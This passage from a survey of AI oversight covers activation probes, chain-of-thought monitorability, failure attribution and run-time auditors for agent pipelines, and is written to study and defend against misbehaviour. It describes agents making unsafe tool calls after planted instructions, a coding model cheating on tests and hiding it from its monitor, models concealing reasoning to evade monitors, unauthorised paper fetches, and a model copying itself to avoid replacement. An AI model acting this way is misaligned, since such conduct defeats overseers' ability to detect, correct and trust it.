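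One probe, which averaged activations over the whole context, had an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% threshold it caught four.

This contrast makes the probe look somewhat worse than it is. The AUROC compares single attempts, whereas the threshold has to allow for the highest-scoring of up to ten safe attempts. The probe also raised no false alarms at either threshold, so both were stricter than the test cases required. Gao had planned this probe as a secondary analysis, and the test had only 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 set in advance.

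The primary probe, which read only the last token of the context, had an AUROC of 0.80. It caught 2 of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold and 20 at the 10% threshold, but its false-alarm rate at the 10% threshold was 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a rate that far above 10% would occur only about 0.2% of the time. A monitor that used only text and other visible information caught 2 and 22 cases at the same thresholds, so activations gave no advantage here.

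### False alarms over a whole run

An agent gives its monitor many chances to be wrong. If each safe step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This rate is 40% for a 10-step run and 64% for a 20-step run. It would be 96% for the 64-turn software-engineering runs in Zhang's survey. To keep it at 5% for a 20-step run, the developer would need a rate of about 0.26% per step, and the stricter threshold would miss more unsafe steps.

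Real steps are not independent, because an odd but harmless phrase on a web page stays in the planner's context and may set off the probe repeatedly. With a 5% false alarm rate per step, the rate for a 10-step run could be anywhere from 5%, if false alarms always occurred together, to 50%, if they never did. The developer should therefore set the threshold using the highest score from each complete safe run.

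Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent safe runs. Certifying with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all safe runs would exceed this threshold takes at least 59 runs. Let c be the score that 5% of all safe runs would exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m runs scored below c. Each run has a 0.95 probability of scoring below c, so the probability that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ, which is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. At the same confidence, a 10% limit takes 29 runs and a 1% limit takes 299.

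Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent runs. In another of Gao's experiments, an agent operated customer-management software through a browser. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but the experiment had only 23 independent safe task templates for setting the threshold, too few even for a 10% limit. The monitor therefore had no valid threshold and never raised an alarm, so reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

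The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble the 59. If the developer switches the literature-review agent from vaccination trials to computer security, they need new safe runs. Even a certified threshold doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch anything.

### Where activations helped

Activations improved detection in Gao's other two settings. In one, the monitor identified high-stakes requests. In the other, it predicted whether a three-billion-weight model would refuse a request, before the model had written anything. The table shows the share of target cases detected at thresholds set for each false-alarm limit:

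| Target | Limit | Text monitor | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 5% | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| High-stakes request | 10% | 66.6% | 74.2% |
| Coming refusal | 5% | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Coming refusal | 10% | 74.1% | 78.2% |

The text monitor for high-stakes requests used only word patterns, so a better one might close much of the gap. The comparison for refusals is more convincing because its text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-weight model. Some of the refusal requests had appeared in training, but on the rest, activations still raised detection at the 5% limit from 62.3% to 70.7%. None of these monitors reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both limits. Both settings also involved single requests, not agent runs.

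Probes have also helped detect cheating by agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time.

### What activations can add to the text

Gao also proves a limit on what a probe can contribute. A model with fixed weights calculates its activation A from its input O, so A = f(O). Once O is known, A provides no further information about any outcome Y:

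I(Y; A | O) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The proof is that any alarm rule h that uses the activation can be rewritten as h(f(O)), a rule that uses the input. Random word choices don't change this, because each sampled word becomes part of the input before the model calculates its next activation.

If the overseer can see the whole input, a probe's advantage must therefore be that it needs less computation or is easier to read. That advantage can still be large, because the proof allows the text monitor unlimited computation and a rule that contains a full copy of the model, and a practical monitor has neither. In the sleeper-agent example, the year 2024 was visible in the input, but someone who didn't know about the trigger would have had no reason to worry about it, whereas the model's activations made the danger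 easy to detect.

Reading activations can also reduce the computation and data needed for oversight. Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, access to a hidden layer reduced the number of transcripts needed.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) compared probes with trained text classifiers on AgentDojo, using a seven-billion-parameter model as the agent. The agent made an unsafe tool call in 141 of the 240 cases with planted instructions. A probe trained to distinguish unsafe cases from all others raised an early flag in all 240, including the 99 where the agent hadn't followed the instructions, so it had learned to detect the attack rather than the agent's response.

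Sinha then retrained the probes on attacked cases only. The best one predicted the unsafe call with an AUROC of 0.853. A classifier based on word frequencies in the same context scored 0.855, so the information was in the text. To catch 90% of the unsafe calls, the probe would have flagged 34% of the safe cases and the text classifier 39%. When Sinha asked the model how likely it was to comply, its forecasts scored only 0.615.

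Probes were better than the best trained text classifier at detecting the attack itself, with an AUROC of 1.000 against 0.908. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses this kind of signal to insert a warning into the model's reasoning, because a model may represent the risk and still make the unsafe call. Detecting exposure is enough for this, since a false alarm adds only a little text.

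Other methods let people read activations without training a separate probe for each question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without saying so. But such descriptions can be wrong. In Sinha's experiment, one mentioned a savings balance when the task was to find the time of a yoga class. A classifier trained on these descriptions scored only 0.570 at predicting unsafe calls.

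When the overseer can't see the whole input, a probe could detect differences that no text monitor could. Suppose a company gives an auditor its agent's transcripts but removes a confidential instruction to play down side effects. Two runs may then have identical visible text but different activations, because only one contained the instruction. The company would have to supply activations from the original run, because activations recalculated from the edited transcript wouldn't reflect the instruction.

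Sinha argues that activations matter when someone has removed or hidden part of the context. The comparisons above don't test this, because they gave the probes and text classifiers the same context. In the literature-review agent, the scaffold logs everything the planner reads, so a probe on the planner can only extract information more easily or with less compute. The writer may receive hidden instructions from its owner, so its activations could contain information missing from the logs, but the developer can't access them.

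### Missed and needless tool calls

A planner can also fail by reporting a vaccination rate from memory when it should have looked it up. The log shows that no search took place, but it doesn't show whether one was needed. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests whether a model's activations contain this information. It counts a tool as necessary if the model answers incorrectly without tools. Probes that read the model's activation before it began to answer predicted these labels with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

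*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains one probe to detect whether a model needs a tool and another to predict whether it will call one. It finds that the coming decision is also readable across most layers. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when the first probe indicates that a search is needed and the second indicates that the model won't run one.

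Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested a similar monitor on recorded agent runs. Their probes were 75.3% accurate for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% accurate for Gemma 3 27B at predicting whether the next step needed a tool. When GPT-OSS replayed 760 episodes, it skipped the tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. However, on the test data the same probe wrongly indicated that a tool was needed on 23% of the steps that didn't require one, so an overseer would soon tire of its warnings in a long run.

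These probes used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as many features, only a few of them active at once. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the test data, but with features, a reviewer can inspect what a probe relies on. For example, a second probe, which rated the risk of an upcoming call, relied partly on features related to passwords and authentication.

Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes to another benchmark without adjusting them. The GPT-OSS probe was correct on 87.7% of steps and the Gemma probe on 77.7%, which they take as evidence that the signal transfers. But their other reported error rates imply that about 88% of the steps in this benchmark required a tool. A monitor that always answered "tool needed" would have been about as accurate as the GPT-OSS probe and more accurate than the Gemma probe. They acknowledge that the thresholds need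 recalibrating for new tools, and these figures don't show that the probes would be useful without recalibration.

A monitor can also wait until the model has written a call. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses the activation at the call's last token to predict whether the call is wrong before it runs. Its baseline is perplexity, which uses only output probabilities to measure how improbable the model's words were.

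### Probes in production

A research agent may read hundreds of pages, so its context can be far longer than the examples its probe was trained on. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

A simple linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose harmful tokens score +10 each and ordinary tokens score −1. If a prompt has 200 harmful tokens, the average is 4.5 with 200 ordinary tokens but about −0.98 with 99,800. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts.

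One alternative is to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. This catches almost every long attack, but a long harmless prompt also has more chances to contain one high-scoring token. A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest window:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
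| Average of token scores | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Same, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The windowed probe performed nearly as well on long prompts after training only on short ones. None of the probes performed well on the disguised attacks, in which another model had rewritten a harmful request as part of a story.

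Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of the prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini did alone, although the margins of error were wide. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed systems that start with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar sequence for monitoring the company's internal agents, in which probes run first, then a model reviews the activity, and then an agent investigates.

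Kramár and colleagues studied only the inputs to a model, whereas Alfano and colleagues monitored whole agent runs, including the user's requests, the model's reasoning and its tool calls. Their probe updates a running summary at every token, so its score can reflect earlier steps. They trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks of runs, such as single requests or actions. To avoid the compounding problem, they set the threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of complete harmless runs in a validation set.

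At that setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. The difference nearly disappeared for whole runs. The probe flagged 94.1% of harmful runs and Kimi flagged 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage was in finding where in a run the harm occurred. It also flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi did (10.8% compared with 7.2%), mostly within harmful runs.

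These results are consistent with Gao's argument. The labels came from a language model that read the text in several steps, so the text already contained the information the probe learned to find. The probe extracted it with much less computation. When the probe ran on its own GPU, monitoring reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

The text monitors did better in some other tests. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi flagged 0.03%, although Kimi evaluated whole sessions while the probe scored every token. The text monitors were also better at identifying isolated harmful requests when the false alarm rate had to be low.

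Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted only successes that the probe hadn't flagged by the end of the response. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker that could test its attacks against the probe might do better. The experiments also didn't test a model that deliberately tries to evade its monitor.

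An alarm may also come too late. Of 2,828 harmful runs, the probe raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865 and after it in 795. It raised no alarm in the other 168. A late alarm can still stop an agent that is searching through files, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent.

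## Reading the text and logs a pipeline leaves

Gradients cannot pass through the text that components exchange, but people and monitors can read it. In the literature-review agent, the scaffold logs every query, search result and note, along with any reasoning the planner writes before it acts. An overseer can check the planner's reasoning for signs of misconduct and, after a bad report, use the log to work out which component went wrong. Neither task requires gradients or activations, but each works only if the log contains the relevant information and the overseer can find it.

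### Monitorability and faithfulness

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from that reasoning. Faithfulness is whether the reasoning reflects what caused the behaviour.

Suppose the planner writes that a paper is essential and that it will use a saved login, then fetches the paper without permission. A monitor could predict the violation from that sentence even if the true cause was a habit of fetching every paywalled paper. The reasoning would be monitorable but unfaithful. The planner could also accurately report a statistical argument that its monitor can't follow, which would be faithful but not monitorable.

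Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to expect useful information in written reasoning. First, hard tasks require models to reason in writing. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a standard language model can pass a result from a later layer back to an earlier one only by writing it down and reading it. Any long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to.

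The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a model could give ordinary words private meanings, or write out the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Some harmful actions also need very little thought. An elaborate plan to sabotage a project would probably leave traces in the text, but the planner could decide within a single forward pass to use a saved login.

Even so, reading the reasoning helps in practice. In OpenAI's evaluations of monitorability, monitors given the reasoning did far better than monitors given only actions and final outputs. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

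Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* against using evidence of faithfulness as evidence of monitorability, or the reverse. In one study, models looked for security flaws in code, and the researchers found a direction in one model's activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning had some connection to the answer.

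Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. They saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but their majority verdict was right only 42% of the time for that model. Always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Of the 34 incorrect analyses produced by three models, the judges labelled only 4 as incorrect. All three judges accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow, although all the functions involved stop at the first null. Two human reviewers agreed with each other much more than the judges agreed with either of them, so the low accuracy was at least partly due to the judges.

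Li and colleagues' other study shows that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can look useful even when the reasoning adds nothing. Models answered factual questions with and without a hint attributed to an authority, and the monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well. Tests of reasoning monitors therefore need a comparison with a monitor that isn't given the reasoning.

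A monitor may not see a model's full reasoning. Some providers release only a summary, which may leave out doubts and changes of mind or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The developer of the literature-review agent can read the planner's raw reasoning, but may get only a summary of the writer's, or nothing.

### How much a monitor can learn

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive limits that apply to any monitor. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. Y is the property of the output that the overseer cares about, such as whether it is an unauthorised fetch. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads both the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. The paper proves that:

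0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning Z adds about Y once the prompt X is known, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the planner's reasoning adds 0.005 nats about whether the planner will make an unauthorised fetch, reading that reasoning can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

The bound is loose when the reasoning is very informative. If half of the outputs are unauthorised fetches and the reasoning always reveals which ones, the uplift is 0.5, but the bound is about 1.18.

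Because Y depends on the output, the reasoning's information about the output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Reasoning helps a monitor only if it adds information about the output, and that information must also bear on whether a violation occurred. Suppose the planner chooses between two databases and independently decides whether to use the saved login, each with even odds. If its reasoning reveals only the database, the monitor gets one bit of information about the output but none about the violation. The uplift is then zero, even if the model needed that reasoning to do its job.

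Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting what the model will do after writing its reasoning. The elicitation error is the monitor's error in judging the resulting output. A monitor would make an elicitation error if it correctly predicted that the planner would use the login but did not recognise that as a violation. Li and colleagues' judges could see the answer, so their mistakes were elicitation errors.

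Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which are not very good at hiding messages in ordinary text. A stronger monitor or more computation per decision can reduce this error. If a model does develop a private code, using the same model as the monitor removes the information gap, because the model can interpret its own reasoning. But an overseer who distrusts the model may not want to rely on its verdict.

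This account covers a single model that reasons and then produces an output. In a pipeline, the planner's reasoning can't reveal mistakes that the search engine or the writer makes later, and neither can a probe on the planner.

### Training reasoning to stay informative

Reinforcement learning usually rewards reasoning only for leading to a good result, so it doesn't reward the model for including details that only a monitor needs. If the reward also depends on a monitor's verdict, the model may learn to misbehave without leaving evidence in its reasoning.

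Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward reasoning for being informative about the output. The model attempts the same prompt several times. For each attempt, the training software compares the probability of the output after its own reasoning with its average probability after the reasoning from all n attempts:

reward for attempt i = (1 / length of output i) × [log p(output i | reasoning i) − log(average over k of p(output i | reasoning k))]

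Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after every piece of reasoning, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning wouldn't help a reader predict the output.

The method caps rewards at the 75th percentile within each group, so the model gains nothing by making its clearest reasoning even clearer. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving words new private meanings. Training doesn't require examples of misconduct or a monitor's output, so it doesn't show the model which monitor to evade.

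The first experiment repaired damage from a common way to save money. Developers often train models to reason more briefly, which can remove steps a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues did this to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, for 200 training steps. A language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how completely it covered the steps and how easily a person could understand it. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two:

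| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

Two of these three tests recovered less than half of the lost monitorability, although the abstract describes recovery of "most or all" of it across the experiments. The original losses were also fairly small on a four-point scale. The training used only science questions and still helped with mathematics, but it restored only a modest part of the deleted text.

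Another experiment started with a small coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating and to hide this from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating by a model trained only to write reasoning of the same length, so length explains little of the improvement.

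The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but the cheating rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of programs that also passed a hidden test rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Anwar and colleagues call this "replacement", because the model mostly switched to reasoning that led to honest solutions. They use "revelation" for cases where the behaviour stays the same but the reasoning exposes it. An overseer may welcome both, but a higher detection rate after replacement doesn't mean that the model's reasoning now reveals more of the same behaviour.

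The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On one set of harmful requests, a language-model monitor read partial reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. A probe on the monitored model's activations improved from 71.4% to 80.2%, so the training made information easier to find in both the reasoning text and the activations.

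A model could game this reward by copying the answer into its reasoning, but removing such copies hardly changed the results. It is less clear whether the gains would last through further training or a determined attempt to evade the monitor.

Anwar and colleagues leave multi-step agent runs to future work because generating and scoring alternatives at every step takes a lot of compute. In the literature-review agent, four runs that start from the same question will have read different pages by the third search. Reasoning from one run may then make no sense in another, so a fair comparison would need several attempts from the same intermediate state. Even then, the method could train only the planner, not the writer.

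### Will the reasoning stay readable?

OpenAI says it tries to monitor its agents without giving them an incentive to obscure their reasoning or evade detection. Its system uses probes, a model reviewer and an investigating agent, followed by a further layer of automated investigation and then a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

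A developer can monitor training runs without letting the monitor's verdict affect the reward, but some indirect pressure may remain. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer may use a monitor to find and fix tasks that allow cheating. Over many training runs, the exploits that survive may be the ones the monitor can't detect.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. A later paper by Pachocki and a team at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), was less optimistic. It examines how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control that reasoning. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved performance without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training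 on model-generated data could increase control over it. The team expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Both abilities are indirect measures, as the team acknowledges, because a model that can hide its reasoning might not do so. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed. A monitor may work well on such a model in ordinary use but fail when the model has a reason to hide something.

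### Messages made of vectors

Developers could also deliberately give up readable messages so that gradients can pass between models. With continuous relaxation, one open-weight model sends another a vector (a list of numbers) instead of words, and the overseer cannot read it.

DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, shows how an overseer might measure the loss, although it passes vectors between its own steps rather than between models. It starts with a block of random words and revises the whole block up to 48 times. At each step it passes on the current words and, for every position, a blend of the vectors for the candidate words.

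In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the longest chain of computation that DiffusionGemma can perform without passing through something a person can read. If the vectors are treated as unreadable, this chain could be up to 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4, the corresponding model that writes one word at a time. If they are readable, the ratio falls to 1.1.

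To find out which figure is more realistic, they cut each blend down to either its eight most probable words or those with a probability of at least 3%. Either cut was enough to match the original performance on tests of mathematics, science and coding. The more probable candidates were mostly guesses at words at the same position or nearby in the final text. DiffusionGemma was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

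This result depends on DiffusionGemma's design, which keeps its vectors close to the vectors for actual words. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes, could make such vectors much harder to interpret. A developer whose models exchange vectors could run the same test on a pipeline by replacing each vector with a few words and measuring the system's performance. A large drop would suggest that the models were exchanging something the words didn't capture.

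### Finding the component that failed

Failure attribution means finding the component and step that caused a failed run. It resembles credit assignment in training, but a developer uses the result to repair the system, so small errors don't average out over thousands of runs. If the investigator attributes the writer component's error to the planner, the developer rewrites the wrong prompt.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how much the log helps. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems:

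- Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task
- Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team
- SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software

Each log contains what every component received and produced. It also includes information about the whole system, such as its tools, settings and code.

For each failure, experts labelled the step at which it became inevitable and the component that acted there. That step isn't always where the first mistake happened. Suppose the planner's notes misstate the size of a trial. If the writer's instructions include checking every figure against the source, the writer can still correct the error, so the label goes to the writer if it misses it. If no component was assigned to check, the label goes to the planner.

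An older benchmark, Who&When, uses a different rule, which assigns the failure to the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Correcting the planner's notes would have saved the run, so the failure is assigned to the planner whether or not the writer was supposed to check them. The first rule helps a developer find a safeguard that failed, while the second helps find where the error entered. Scores on the two benchmarks therefore measure slightly different skills.

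Chen and colleagues' main investigator was a language-model agent that could look up any part of a log. Given the full log and the correct answer to the original task, it identified the right component in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Its accuracy fell when they removed information:

| What the investigator had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
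| Outputs and information about the system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Full log and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Inputs and system information helped much more together than separately, which makes sense because an investigator needs to know both what a component received and what its job was. If a report omits the size of a trial, the report alone doesn't show whether the planner or the writer left it out. The planner's notes show which one did, and the writer's instructions show whether it should have asked for the missing figure.

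Rerunning the system from a suspected step identified the right step in only about six more of the 220 failures, and the right component in two more. The experiment used fairly simple checks on single steps, so a more thorough search might do better. Reruns also need an environment that the investigator can restore.

Even with the full log, the investigator misidentified the step in roughly seven out of ten failures. In real use it would often do worse, because the developer may not know the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Before the experts discussed difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

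Some failures are particularly hard to trace because their effects appear late. In Magentic-One, the investigator found only 8% of the failure steps in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. A broken script leaves an error message immediately, but an early planning mistake may look reasonable until a search based on it fails. For example, the literature-review agent's planner could choose a bad definition of "cash payment" at the start and then carry out every later step correctly.

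### Newer ways to read a failed run

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that follows errors backwards through the log. A language model first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. Starting from the visible failure, the method traces that information back to its sources and marks where errors entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This narrows the possible causes to at most four. The model then judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure, without rerunning the system to check.

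Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on the same benchmark, Who&When. They also trained probes on the activations of small open models as those models read the logs. The table shows how often each approach found the right step:

| Approach | Short logs (about 9 steps) | Long logs (about 29 steps) |
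|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt, in Liao and colleagues' comparison | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Error tracing with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, best of three prompts | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.6% | 28.6% |

Recent models did about as well when asked directly as GPT-4o did with an elaborate tracing procedure. The studies used different numbers of logs, so small differences between their results mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they tested only 28 long logs and that the best model found the right step in 11.

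Better models may not automatically improve the tracing method either. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on short logs fell to about 40%. Tracing clearly helped GPT-4o, though, because its accuracy on long logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7% when they removed the branch that follows errors through the log.

The probes use activations from the model reading the log, not from the agent that failed, so an overseer could use a small open model to investigate a pipeline whose components all belong to other companies. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but fail to state it. That may be partly right, but the probes were also trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, and the prompted models were not. Some of the probes' advantage may come from learning where failures tend to occur in that benchmark.

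All the Who&When logs contain only outputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible for a developer to attribute reliably. A better model for reading the log can't fully make up for the missing inputs, but a scaffold can record them with little overhead.

### Raising an alarm during the run

Finding the cause afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already sent a misleading report to a hospital. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a model with seven billion weights to monitor runs in progress. After each step, the model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that identifies the step and component at fault.

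The researchers built a collection of about 2,300 runs on mathematics, coding and general agent tasks. Some failures occurred naturally, and several language-model judges located the errors that caused them. They created other failures by inserting an error into a successful run and letting the agents continue, keeping the result only if the run then failed.

In the first stage of training, the auditor saw pairs of partial runs that differed by a single step. It had to answer "continue" for the run that ended just before the decisive error and raise an alarm for the run that included it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the auditor for naming the right component and a step close to the right one. On a measure that combines missed errors with wrongly placed alarms, the auditor scored 66.4 with both stages and 50.4 with the second stage alone.

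The auditor raised a false alarm in 2.4% of the error-free runs and identified the exact step of the error in 59.5% of the failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, raised a false alarm in 43.2% and identified the step in 54.0%. These false-alarm rates are for complete runs, so they already include false alarms that accumulate over many steps. The auditor's lower rate is a large practical advantage, because few people would keep using a monitor that interrupted two good runs in five.

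The auditor's advantage was smaller on general agent tasks, the ones most like literature reviews. On the combined measure, it scored 48.7 on these tasks, compared with 41.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scored 78.9 on coding and 77.4 on mathematics. Errors in code or arithmetic are often visible in the step itself, whereas a wrong fact from a web page may look normal.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the auditor found the right step 57.7% of the time on Who&When, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. Those percentages can't come from the same number of runs. They fit 15 of 26 for the auditor and 16 of 42 for GPT-4.1, perhaps because the score counts only runs in which the model raised an alarm. If so, the two models found the right step in about the same number of runs, and the trained auditor raised fewer alarms but was right more often when it did.

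An overseer also needs to know what the auditor counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues call a run "safe" if it succeeds without a step whose correction would have changed the outcome. The planner could fetch a paper without permission, and the run would still count as safe if it produced an excellent report. Their auditor learned to let such runs continue, so it could help developers prevent bad reports but couldn't replace a monitor for misconduct. A developer could try the same training with partial runs that end just before and just after a violation, but would first have to label the violations.

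The auditor reads each step together with its result, so an alarm comes too late to stop the action that caused it but stops the next one. This is early enough to keep a bad search result out of the final report, but to stop an email, the scaffold would have to hold it until the auditor had read it.

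## Whether safety measured on a model holds for the pipeline

A monitor can catch an agent's misconduct only once the agent is running, but developers want to know beforehand how it is likely to behave. The easiest evidence to get is often the safety scores that the model's maker has already published. However, a pipeline built on a model that passed its safety tests may still be unsafe.

Suppose the literature-review agent's planner began as a published chat model that refused nearly every harmful request in its maker's tests. To conclude from those results that the agent is safe, the developer has to assume that the model's answers to test questions predict what it does when it can act, and that the scaffold gives it essentially the same task as the tests did. Even if both assumptions held, later tool-use training might have made the model less safe, and components that are safe separately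 can still cause harm together.

### Do answers predict actions?

Many safety tests work like questionnaires. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited set of tests, the model is babysitting and must choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are poor evidence about the safety of an agent built on the same model. They compare these tests with personality questionnaires, which measure extraversion only if high scorers also behave in an outgoing way.

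They identify four differences between answering a questionnaire and working as an agent: what the model reads, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings, and how it processes information. One of their examples illustrates the first. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow, that it has access to the file system, and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent in that situation would see colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about the new version, a fire safety policy and a list of files. It would have to work out that the new version was its replacement and that it could copy itself.

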